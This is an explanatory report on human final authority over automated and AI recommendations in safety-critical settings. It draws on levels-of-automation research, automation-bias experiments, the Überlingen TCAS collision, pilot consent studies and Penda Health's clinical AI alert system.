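# Human final authority over AI recommendations in safety-critical decisions

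## From recommendation to decision: the steps and the basic terms

Under human final authority over AI recommendations, a computer system works out what should be done and proposes it, and a person decides whether it happens. For example, software may propose a drug dose to a doctor, a cockpit system may propose a manoeuvre to a pilot, or an AI agent may propose undoing a faulty software update and wait for an engineer to agree. The arrangement is older than today's AI. Much of its vocabulary comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and the classic research dealt with autopilots, process plants and undersea robots.

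A *recommendation* is an action or judgement that a system proposes to a person. It has no effect until the agreed conditions for acting on it are met. *Final authority* is the power to decide whether to act on a recommendation as given, act on a changed version or do nothing.

### One valve, seven steps

In an invented but realistic case, one operator is on night shift in the control room of a chemical plant. A software assistant reads the plant's sensors and proposes actions. It can move valves itself, but only after the operator agrees.

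At 03:10 the liquid in a storage vessel starts to rise faster than it should. This is the *trigger*, the event that starts the exchange. It can fail to come because a level gauge has stuck, or it can come late. Plants already use automatic controllers to correct small deviations, and Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that such a controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control.

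The assistant calculates that the vessel will overflow in nine minutes, and its *recommendation* is to close the inlet valve. The recommendation may be wrong even if the diagnosis is right. Closing the inlet might send pressure back to a pump upstream. If opening the drain would have been better, the operator never hears of that option.

The next step is the *display*. The message appears on a screen that already shows a dozen alarms. It may be on a page the operator does not have open, and it may give the proposed action without the readings it is based on.

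The operator presses a key to silence the tone. This *acknowledgement* signals that the message has arrived or that someone has seen it, but not that the operator agrees with it. Problems arise when a supervisor or the software treats the keypress as consent, or when the operator silences the tone by reflex and goes back to a phone call.

The operator makes no decision until the fifth step. *Acceptance* means deliberately adopting the recommendation as one's own decision, and an *override* is a decision that departs from it. The operator may mistakenly accept bad advice or reject good advice. The operator also has little time. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called away from other work by a message has had no such preparation and must decide knowing very little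 about the current state of the process.

If the operator accepts the recommendation, *execution* follows. This can go wrong if the valve sticks half open, or if the plant changes after the operator looks at it and before the command arrives. The exchange should then end with a *closing message* to both sides, stating that it is over, what the decision was and who made it. Without one, the operator may believe the valve is shut while the assistant is still waiting for confirmation from the valve, or the day shift may find a closed valve with no recorded reason and open it.

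### Ten levels of automation

Designers choose how much of this sequence the machine performs on its own. The best-known scale for that choice comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Sheridan's later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the two engineers proposed their levels to counter the common view at the time that a system was either automated or not. The table below paraphrases the shortened version in general use and adds a last column showing what happens if the person does not respond.

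| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| **4** | **Proposes one action** | **Nothing happens** |
| **5** | **Proposes one action and performs it if the person approves** | **Nothing happens** |
| **6** | **Announces an action and performs it unless the person vetoes it in time** | **The action goes ahead** |
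| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it is programmed to see a need | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Acts with no reference to the person | The action goes ahead |

The question of who has the final say arises at levels 4, 5 and 6. Below level 4, the computer doesn't recommend a single action for the person to accept or refuse. Above level 6, the computer acts and the person learns of it afterwards, if at all. In the valve example, the assistant at level 4 proposes closing the valve, and the operator closes it by hand or leaves it open. At level 5, the assistant closes the valve only after the operator says yes, which is called approval before action. At level 6, the assistant closes it unless the operator stops it, which is called action unless vetoed.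 If the operator has left the room, the valve stays open at level 5, as if they had refused, and closes at level 6, as if they had agreed.

The shortened list leaves out parts of the original 1978 table, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) revisited in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. The table ran to three pages and set out the human's functions beside the computer's: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the human what happened. At level 6 of the original, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". In the version that most later work reproduces, the human has a restricted time to veto, which may not be enough. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the wording of level 6 implies a stop function that the table does not include.

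### Four functions

Because a single number does not show which part of the work the machine has taken over, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens separated four functions in 2000 that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the valve case, the assistant gathers the readings and forecasts the overflow by itself. It then proposes an action, but carries it out only if a person approves. Another plant might automate the first two functions just as fully but leave the other two to a person, who would turn the valve by hand.

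The separation helps show where the person has authority, but not how much. Johnson and colleagues ask who holds the power when one party collects and filters the options and the other has no independent way of knowing what they were. On the scale, fetching options ranks below selecting one. But when the software shows an operator only "close the inlet", the operator has the final say on that action without being offered the drain valve as an alternative.

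### What the scales do not predict

The main criticism of such scales is that they describe how tasks are allocated but do not predict how people will behave under that allocation. The 1978 table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", such as closing one valve. A night shift involves many overlapping steps and several people and machines, and Johnson and colleagues argue that researchers stretched the levels to cover work of that kind. Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than he and Verplank expected, and he adds in his textbook that the original paper was never intended to guide design.

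Some researchers claim that the stages and levels of automation predict human performance. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments and found that as the degree of automation rises, routine performance improves and workload falls, but people know less about what is going on and cope worse when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect (the taller the tree, the harder it falls).

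In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning found that 14 of those 18 experiments used only students, and that the predicted pattern mostly disappears in the other four. In their own experiment, licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scale simulator. The degree of automation made no difference to routine performance or workload, and the operators' awareness of the situation rose with more automation, whereas the model predicts that it falls. The paper also reports that several airlines added the levels to their policies and later removed them, because pilots combine the autopilot, autothrottle and other features in ways that don't fit a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the room had found the levels useful, and nobody had.

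The dispute remains unresolved. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, again tested the model with expert operators in a full-scope simulator and concluded that the trade-offs were absent. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the study had not properly tested the effect. For this report, it is enough that the scale can specify whether the assistant waits for the operator's approval or acts unless the operator objects, although it cannot show whether the operator will look at the gauge before answering.

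### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation, or on the lack of a warning, against other available evidence. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite signs that contradict it, as when the operator closes the inlet as recommended while a working gauge shows a normal level. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the operator overlooks a rising gauge because the assistant gave no warning.

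*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the standard experiment. In a simplified flight task, eighty students kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button at each waypoint on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Over 100 events, the aid was right 88 times, gave no prompt six times, and gave a wrong prompt six times.

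In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka reports that students with the aid missed on average 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aided group also followed 3.92 of the six wrong prompts (about 65%), even though accurate instruments were on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and one student followed none. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 81% of the time when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith does not explain their errors. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

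Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. It got about eleven more right on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and about six fewer on the other 12. At those rates, the advantage would disappear if the aid failed on roughly one event in five. The count also gives every event equal weight, although some events in a chemical plant are more serious than others.

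Skitka's group then tested several remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either error, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each prompt. Telling students that they must check every prompt did not reliably help. Students whose training described the two errors and how to prevent them followed fewer wrong prompts, on average 2.59 of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

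These were undergraduates working for course credit, but one simulator trial suggests that professionals may not do better. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), researchers reminded pilots that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire and later showed them a false fire message. Virtually all of them shut down an engine, though they answered on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

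### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had argued in 1983 that the operator's job in industrial process control itself makes such failures likely. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can, she wrote, and leave operators an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, chiefly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, at a time when something has already gone wrong and the operator needs to be better than average. Bainbridge called judging the computer's decisions "an impossible task", because the plant installed the computer to make better decisions than the operator. Having the computer give advice does not solve the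 problem, since people who follow instructions react more slowly than people who work out the action themselves, and they get no practice in working it out. Her remedies included alarms on the alarms, regular hands-on control or simulator practice, and computers that decide by methods and at a pace the operator can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. The most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because operators hardly ever have to intervene. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply the argument to their own discipline, whose standard remedies of training, procedures, design and more automation can also enlarge the problem they address.

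## What it means to have the last word

A person can hold final authority on paper and still be unable to use it. *Formal authority* is final authority as the rules, the job description or the interface assign it. The operator in the chemical plant has it because the assistant cannot close the inlet valve without their approval. *Effective authority* is the final authority the operator can actually use at 03:10, given their time, information, skill and freedom to disagree. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, warns that a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means to do so.

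An operator can have the last word without being in control, because deciding is only part of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A job description that gives the operator the last word covers only the deciding. If a level gauge is stuck or a valve does not respond, the operator's decision may achieve nothing.

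### Five conditions for effective authority

Effective authority requires knowledge, time, a real alternative, the power to act and freedom from penalty for disagreeing. A plant operator who lacks any one of these does not have effective authority, even with the other four.

Suppose the operator has the full nine minutes and working controls, but cannot tell whether the assistant's forecast is sound. They are free to refuse its recommendation but have no grounds for doing so. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, Olson (2001) describes a study of pilots who used a complex flight-planning aid. The pilots often followed the aid's risky suggestions when it failed to consider where hazardous weather was heading. Olson counts this as a loss of authority, because the aid's reasoning was too complex for a pilot to check. According to Gaube and colleagues, the knowledge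 condition requires that the relevant sign be available and that the person notice it and interpret it correctly. A gauge reading may be on a page that nobody has open, or the operator may see it and misread it.

An operator may know which gauges to compare and whom to call at the pump to check the forecast, but with twenty seconds instead of nine minutes, they don't have time to do either. According to the research Olson reviews, people under time pressure use less of the available information and tend to stick to one strategy.

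An operator has no real alternative to a recommendation to drain a vessel if the drain valve is locked for maintenance. The operator understands the recommendation, has time to think and may say no, but then the vessel overflows. Pilots face a similar problem in a category III approach, an automatic landing in very poor visibility. As Olson points out, landing by hand in these conditions is beyond human ability, so a pilot who dislikes what the autopilot is doing has to give the automation different instructions rather than take over.

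The operator lacks the power to act if they see pressure building at the pump and cancel the closure, but the valve ignores commands until it has finished moving. The 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, Japan, comes close to this. The copilot accidentally engaged the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway, while the crew was still trying to land. The aircraft's design did not let pilots override the autopilot by pushing against it on the controls. The aircraft pitched up steeply and stalled, and 264 people died. The crash is only a partial example because the crew also did not understand what the autopilot was doing or realise that disengaging it would resolve the conflict.

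Finally, the operator may have everything except the freedom to disagree. Perhaps each refusal means a written report and a conversation with the plant manager, while an acceptance needs no explanation. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. Fear of a penalty can also make people reject good advice. US guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation lists "fear of later FAA scrutiny" among the reasons why a crew might hesitate to follow a collision-avoidance instruction that takes the aircraft off its cleared altitude. (The FAA, or Federal Aviation Administration, regulates US aviation.)

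### Approval, veto and limits nobody can override

Designers can divide authority between person and machine in three main ways, which make different demands on the person. Requiring the person's approval before the machine acts protects against unwanted actions, but it is safe only where waiting is safe. In the plant, there will be an overflow if the operator never answers.

When the machine acts unless vetoed, the operator has the same formal right to refuse, but to use it they have to notice the announcement, judge it and reach the control before the veto period ends. If any of the five conditions is weak, the machine's choice stands. The advantage is that a correct action still happens when the operator is busy or out of the room.

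The third arrangement is a limit that the person cannot override. Most aircraft with electronic flight controls, for example, prevent the pilot from flying too fast or overstressing the airframe. Such a limit works even when the pilot is confused or slow. The drawback is what Olson calls the responsibility-authority double bind, in which the captain remains legally and morally responsible for the flight but cannot take every action it may require. Olson's example is the 1988 crash of an Airbus A320 at a French air display. He attributes it to the pilot's inability to understand and override preprogrammed flight limits during a low, slow pass that the designers had not foreseen.

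A hard limit gives the last word to the designer, who decided years earlier without seeing the situation. A pilot who may be unable to intervene later has to anticipate the conflict before choosing a course of action, and Olson doubts that anyone can always do this. He asks that the benefit of such limits, such as preventing a stall, outweigh the possible harm, and that training teach pilots where the limits lie so that they stay away from them. He does not argue for abolishing the limits.

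### What airline pilots prefer

For *Automation Management Strategies* (2000), Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter asked 206 airline pilots which of three strategies they preferred: approval before action, action unless vetoed, or full automation. The pilots strongly preferred approval before action, most often citing control. They had some reason to want this, since 78.2% said that automation had surprised them at some point.

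When time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical, pilots shifted towards letting the automation act unless they vetoed it. The last case is easy to understand, because a mistake would do little harm. The other two are more awkward, because a pilot with no time to approve an action also has little time to examine and veto it. Choosing the veto under pressure therefore means giving up effective authority for speed, which may be worthwhile if the automation is usually right. The survey results are pilots' stated preferences, not evidence of which arrangement leads to better flying. Asking for approval does not ensure a proper check either. In a simulator study that Olson cites, time pressure made pilots worse at spotting problems with air traffic clearances that the automation was carrying out.

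Many of the pilots also complained that overriding the automation was too easy, too difficult, or both. Olson cites an earlier report on this research, in which more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding concerned reprogramming the automation and the rest concerned taking manual control. Pilots could usually switch the automation off, but had more trouble getting it to do something slightly different.

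### Answers other than yes and no

That difficulty suggests that "yes" and "no" buttons are not enough. Chin and colleagues use the term *requisite variety* for having enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way of a goal, and two possible replies may be too few for a complicated plant.

Gaube and colleagues give a longer list of possible responses in a worked example about air traffic control, where an AI system predicts conflicts between aircraft and recommends new flight paths. A controller can accept a recommendation, modify it (for instance by adjusting one parameter), or override it and use their own judgement. They can check with a pilot, a supervisor or ground staff. If the risk is high, they can temporarily disable the function and return to manual procedures. They can also escalate the problem to technical support or log it for later study. The list illustrates how an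 organisation might document its oversight, and is not based on observations of how often controllers choose each response.

Each of the extra answers has a drawback. If the plant operator modifies the recommendation and closes the inlet halfway, the assistant's forecast no longer applies, so someone has to work out whether half is enough. Sending a colleague to look at the vessel uses up some of the nine minutes. Disabling the assistant stops its bad advice, but also any good advice it would have given later that night. Escalating may bring in someone who knows more, but the vessel keeps filling until that person answers, so the operator needs to know whether the decision is still theirs in the meantime.

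Not everyone who receives a recommendation has all these options. In the same framework's example of automated insulin delivery, a person with diabetes can accept the suggested dose, give a different one, change the temporary glucose target, check their blood with a finger prick or turn the automation off, but the example doesn't list an on-call expert to consult. In air traffic control, authority may be spread over several people, with controllers making immediate decisions for their own sectors and supervisors deciding whether to switch a system on or off, which works as long as everyone knows whose decision is final.

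### How TCAS issues an instruction

Two authorities can also give a person opposite instructions when there is no time to ask which to follow. The best-documented case involves the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), the last defence against a mid-air collision. International documents call this type of equipment an airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS).

TCAS works independently of air traffic control. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study of the Überlingen accident, explains that TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and uses the replies to work out their distance, bearing, altitude and closing speed. From these it calculates the closest point of approach and the time left to reach it. Above 20,000 feet, TCAS sounds a traffic alert when less than 48 seconds remain. The crew should then look for the other aircraft and get ready,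 but not manoeuvre, because the bearing on the display is too imprecise to guide a manoeuvre.

At 35 seconds, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". If both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate by radio so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The pilot must respond at once, without waiting for clearance from the ground, and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds. If the first advisory is not working, TCAS can call for 2,500 feet per minute or reverse the direction.

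This is level 4 on the ten-level scale. TCAS proposes a single action and the pilot carries it out by hand. The pilot's choice also affects the other aircraft. According to training objectives attached to ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter from the United Nations aviation agency to its member states, a crew that ignores an advisory restricts the options of the other aircraft's system and makes it less effective than if the first aircraft had no such equipment.

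### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Zurich controlled that airspace, and the one controller on duty was moving between two workstations ten feet apart to deal with a late arrival at another airport. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict warning and the main telephone system. The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident bureau, and from the FAA's case study.

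| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic alert | Traffic alert | |
| 21:34:49 | | | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | Crew begins to descend; TCAS calls "climb" | TCAS calls "descend" | |
| 21:34:58 | | Pilot disconnects the autopilot and descends | |
| 21:35:03 | | | Repeats the instruction to the Tupolev, whose crew acknowledges it |
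| 21:35:10 | | TCAS calls "increase descent" | |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports a TCAS descent | Busy at the other workstation |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS calls "increase climb" | | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds between the "climb" advisory and the collision, and spent part of that time disagreeing. Three seconds after the advisory, the copilot said, "It says climb." The instructor in the right-hand seat replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying briefly pulled back on the control column, which stopped the descent from getting steeper. Then the controller repeated the instruction to descend and reported traffic at two o'clock, to the right, although the Boeing was approaching from the left. The pilot pushed the column forward again.

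Formal authority in that cockpit was unclear. The airline's documents named the pilot in the left-hand seat as commander, while the Russian aviation ministry's documents named the instructor. The BFU concluded that the instructor was in command. The copilot, who twice pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, had no official function on the flight.

The instructor could physically have ordered a climb, and it would have worked, but he lacked time and a dependable way of knowing which source to trust. The controller was in a similar position, because TCAS did not transmit its advisories to the ground. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it, while the controller was busy on another radio channel. Even that crew, which followed its advisory, took about 14 seconds to reach the descent rate that the designers expected within five.

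A third person, a controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, could see the danger but had no authority over either aircraft. The controller received an automatic conflict warning and tried to call Zurich three times in the last 48 seconds, but nobody answered. The controller had a working radio and could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but lacked the formal authority to do so. Regulations required controllers to coordinate with the responsible colleague before acting outside their own area, and they did this by telephone.

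### Who takes precedence

Both crews were following the procedures they had learned. The Tupolev's flight manual ranked air traffic control's instructions first and described TCAS as an additional instrument. The Boeing's operator had based its manual on FAA guidance that clearly required crews to follow an advisory. The equipment manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller has priority. The BFU listed these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the systemic causes of the accident.

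In 1997, ICAO had circulated training objectives under which a pilot who receives conflicting instructions from a controller and TCAS should follow TCAS, because the controller may not know about the advisory. Few pilots would have looked for guidance there. A near miss in January 2001 had also been a warning. A Japanese controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed the controller instead of the TCAS advisory to climb, while a DC-10 followed its own advisory to descend towards the 747. The aircraft narrowly missed each other, but the 747's sudden final manoeuvre seriously injured nine people. Law (2002), in *ACAS Bulletin 1*, a safety notice from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, described another case in which a controller's instruction contradicted an advisory, and urged crews to follow advisories. The Überlingen collision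 happened while Law was preparing the bulletin.

ICAO's council adopted clearer rules in March 2003, and they took effect that November. ICAO's amended *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The British version, the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, also covers controllers, who must not try to change the flight path after a pilot reports an advisory until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The controller also stops being responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by its manoeuvre, until the controller acknowledges that the aircraft has resumed, or is resuming, its clearance.

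Priority can shift between the controller and TCAS during a flight. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Bulletin 19* states that a controller's clearance comes first unless TCAS has issued an advisory. A pilot who sees another aircraft on the display may not manoeuvre on their own initiative. Once the conflict is over, the controller's clearance takes priority again.

One reason for this order is that TCAS, according to FlightGlobal, updates faster and more accurately than the controller's radar, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. Seeing the other aircraft does not justify ignoring the advisory, since the pilot may be looking at the wrong one. Crews do not always follow the rule, however. David Learmount describes a near miss in which a Boeing 767's crew had just heard a controller say "climb immediately" when TCAS instructed them to descend. They climbed, and passed an Airbus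 A319 with 400 feet of vertical separation.

Engineers also changed the equipment. TCAS version 7.1, published in 2008, can reverse its advisories in more of the situations where two aircraft chase each other up or down. It also uses the instruction "level off" in place of "adjust vertical speed", which pilots sometimes answered by moving the wrong way. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists version 7.1 and a newer system, ACAS Xa/Xo, as the only ones mandated in Europe.

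### Whether the pilot still has the last word

Pilots formally keep their authority. ICAO procedures require them to follow TCAS advisories, but also provide that nothing in the procedures prevents pilots from using their "best judgement and full authority" to avert a collision. Pilots also physically control the aircraft, and TCAS II as the two crews used it could not fly the manoeuvre by itself.

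In practice, pilots have little room for judgement because they have five seconds to respond, cannot check the calculation and may not rely on the controller or their own eyes. The clearest grounds for refusing an advisory are dangers TCAS may not account for, such as a stall, windshear or the ground, and the procedures give the warning systems for those dangers priority over TCAS. So a pilot who rightly refuses an advisory will often be following another warning system. Under the US guidance, a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

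The pilot therefore keeps formal final authority, but has effective authority only over the exceptions. The people who wrote the rule made the main choice, between following the controller and following TCAS, before takeoff. It makes sense to settle this in advance because each advisory is safe only if the other crew follows its own, and two captains who cannot speak to each other cannot agree on an exception. Following a prompt unchecked led the students in the flight-task experiment into errors, but it is the correct procedure in a cockpit with half a minute left. The plant operator, who has nine minutes and no second operator to coordinate with, has much less reason to give up the decision.

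## Acknowledging, accepting and acting on a recommendation

When a pilot follows a TCAS advisory, the aircraft's climb or descent is the evidence. In most other workplaces, the evidence is a click on a button labelled "OK", "Confirm" or "Accept". That click may mean that the person saw the message, understood it or agreed with it, or that somebody carried it out. Each of these can happen without the next. In the chemical plant, for example, an operator could click "OK" on the assistant's message "Close inlet valve, overflow in nine minutes" and the valve could still be open.

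| What happened | How it can stop there | What would show that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| The operator saw the message | The operator thinks it is about the neighbouring vessel | The operator opens or dismisses the message |
| The operator understood it | The operator knows which valve it means and why, but expects the closure to damage a pump upstream | The operator can describe what will happen if the valve closes |
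| The operator agreed with it | The operator decides to close the valve, but a phone call interrupts before they send the command | The operator makes a choice that is separate from dismissing the message |
| The plant carried it out | (last step) | A sensor on the valve shows that it is shut |

A recommended action can also happen without the operator having understood or agreed to it. An operator who presses "Accept" just to clear the screen still sets off the closure. If a colleague closes the inlet for an unrelated repair, it will look from the log as if the operator followed the advice. If the log holds only one click, an investigator cannot tell whether the operator misread the message, rejected it for a good reason or never looked at it. These cases need different remedies, since a larger display helps an operator who did not see the message but not one who disagreed with it.

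### Approval without detection

When a system needs a person's approval before it acts, that approval is a safeguard only if the person knows what they are approving. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. The pilots flew eight descent scenarios while responding to clearances, which are air traffic control instructions that permit a flight to take a given route or altitude. Each scenario contained a different conflict that the pilot had to notice to stop the automation from going ahead.

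Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, describe two kinds of conflict. In a *goal conflict*, the clearance is wrong for the flight. It may clash with a regulation or another restriction, or be impossible to follow, like an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an *implementation conflict*, the clearance is sound, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries out the clearance in an unexpected way.

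Pilots often failed to notice the conflicts and let the automation proceed. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss those in which the automation did more than they expected. In Olson's example from the 757, when a pilot enters a new landing runway, the flight computer deletes the altitude restrictions stored for the descent, because a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction. If the change is only to a parallel runway, the controller still expects the aircraft to meet those restrictions. Pilots did not expect the deletion, so they often did not check for it.

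Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to look at the instruments that should confirm what they expect, rather than scanning all of them. They can then notice when an expected action doesn't happen, but an unexpected action may show up on a page they have no reason to open. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who did open the page that would have revealed an error still missed it among rows of similar-looking numbers, because they saw the information without understanding it.

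Time pressure and a system that automatically loaded clearances into the flight computer both made detection worse. Pilots who used the system knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft then climbed, some of them began troubleshooting the autopilot, even though it was doing what they had approved.

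Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that both high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation contributed to missed conflicts. Pilots who distrust a machine evidently do not always know where to look.

In medicine, a patient's signature means little as *informed consent* if the patient does not know what the surgeon will do. Similarly, a pilot who approves a runway change has not knowingly agreed to lose the altitude restrictions, even though the approval lets the computer delete them. Nobody can check every consequence of every command, so in much routine flying pilots are content to leave the details to the computer. But this relies on the computer filling in the details as the pilot would want, and the experiment tested cases where it did not. Pilots are asked for approval so that they can catch such cases, which they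 cannot do if they have not noticed anything wrong.

Because every scenario contained a conflict, the experiment shows how pilots cope with conflicts, but not how often conflicts arise on ordinary flights.

### How AI Consult gets a clinician's attention

The best field evidence on what people do after acknowledging a recommendation comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of academic training and a supervised internship. As the officer fills in the patient's record, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, which checks them for mistakes.

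The first version of the tool, introduced in February 2024, worked only when the clinician pressed a button. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months, and that clinicians might skip the tool when a case looked familiar. Clinicians rated about a third of its answers, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs-up.

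A thumbs-up evidently shows that a clinician liked an answer, but little about what they did with it. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the system's first version. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in the record as a result. Some of those records needed no change, since the physicians had safety concerns about only 37% of the initial notes.

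*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version of Penda's tool, from January 2025. Each time the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the model automatically returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns and appears as a check mark. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing. The clinician may then change the record or leave it as it was.

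The software therefore requires clinicians to acknowledge a recommendation but lets them decide whether to accept it. Penda first tried running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back, even if the software's advice was good, so Penda moved the check earlier.

Acknowledging an alert could also trigger a new one. If a clinician was typing notes when a red alert appeared about an earlier step, acknowledging it counted as leaving the notes field. The model then checked the half-written notes, found them incomplete and raised another red alert. Engineers found this cycle in testing and changed the software so that acknowledging an alert no longer triggered a check.

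Penda also had to decide which problems should trigger a red alert. Missing vital signs did, because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Gaps in the patient's history triggered too many red alerts at first, so Penda relaxed that threshold so clinicians would not start ignoring the alerts.

### The "left in red" rate

Everyone has to acknowledge a red alert, so counting acknowledgements would show very little. Penda instead tracks the *left in red* rate, the share of visits in which the model's final output for any part of the record was red. When the clinician changes the record, the model checks it again, and will probably return yellow or green if the change dealt with the problem. The rate depends on what the record contains at the end of the visit and does not show why a problem remains. Korom and colleagues point out that the clinician may not have seen the alert,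 may have dismissed it unread, or may have read it and disagreed.

Their study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult. For the others, the model logged its outputs without showing them, so the researchers could calculate how many of those clinicians' visits would have ended in red.

At the start, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts left about as many problems in place as those who could not. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound, so bad advice did not explain the result.

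Part of the trouble was technical, because responses came too slowly in busy clinics and red alerts did not always appear. Engineers fixed both problems during the first month. In March, Penda also began coaching clinicians. A respected colleague in each clinic showed others how to use the tool, and managers presented cases in which acting on a red alert had improved care. Some clinicians had been writing up visits after patients had collected their medicine, which was too late for advice about the prescription, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. It also sent each clinician their left-in-red rate and a comparison with their colleagues' rates.

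The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The study does not separate the effect of the repairs from the effect of the coaching that followed. Not all of the fall came from clinicians correcting their work after an alert, because the share of visits in which the model's *first* output was red also fell, from 45% to 35%. This suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid some of the problems beforehand. By the end, the best-performing tenth of clinicians left no visits in red, while those with the highest rates slipped back.

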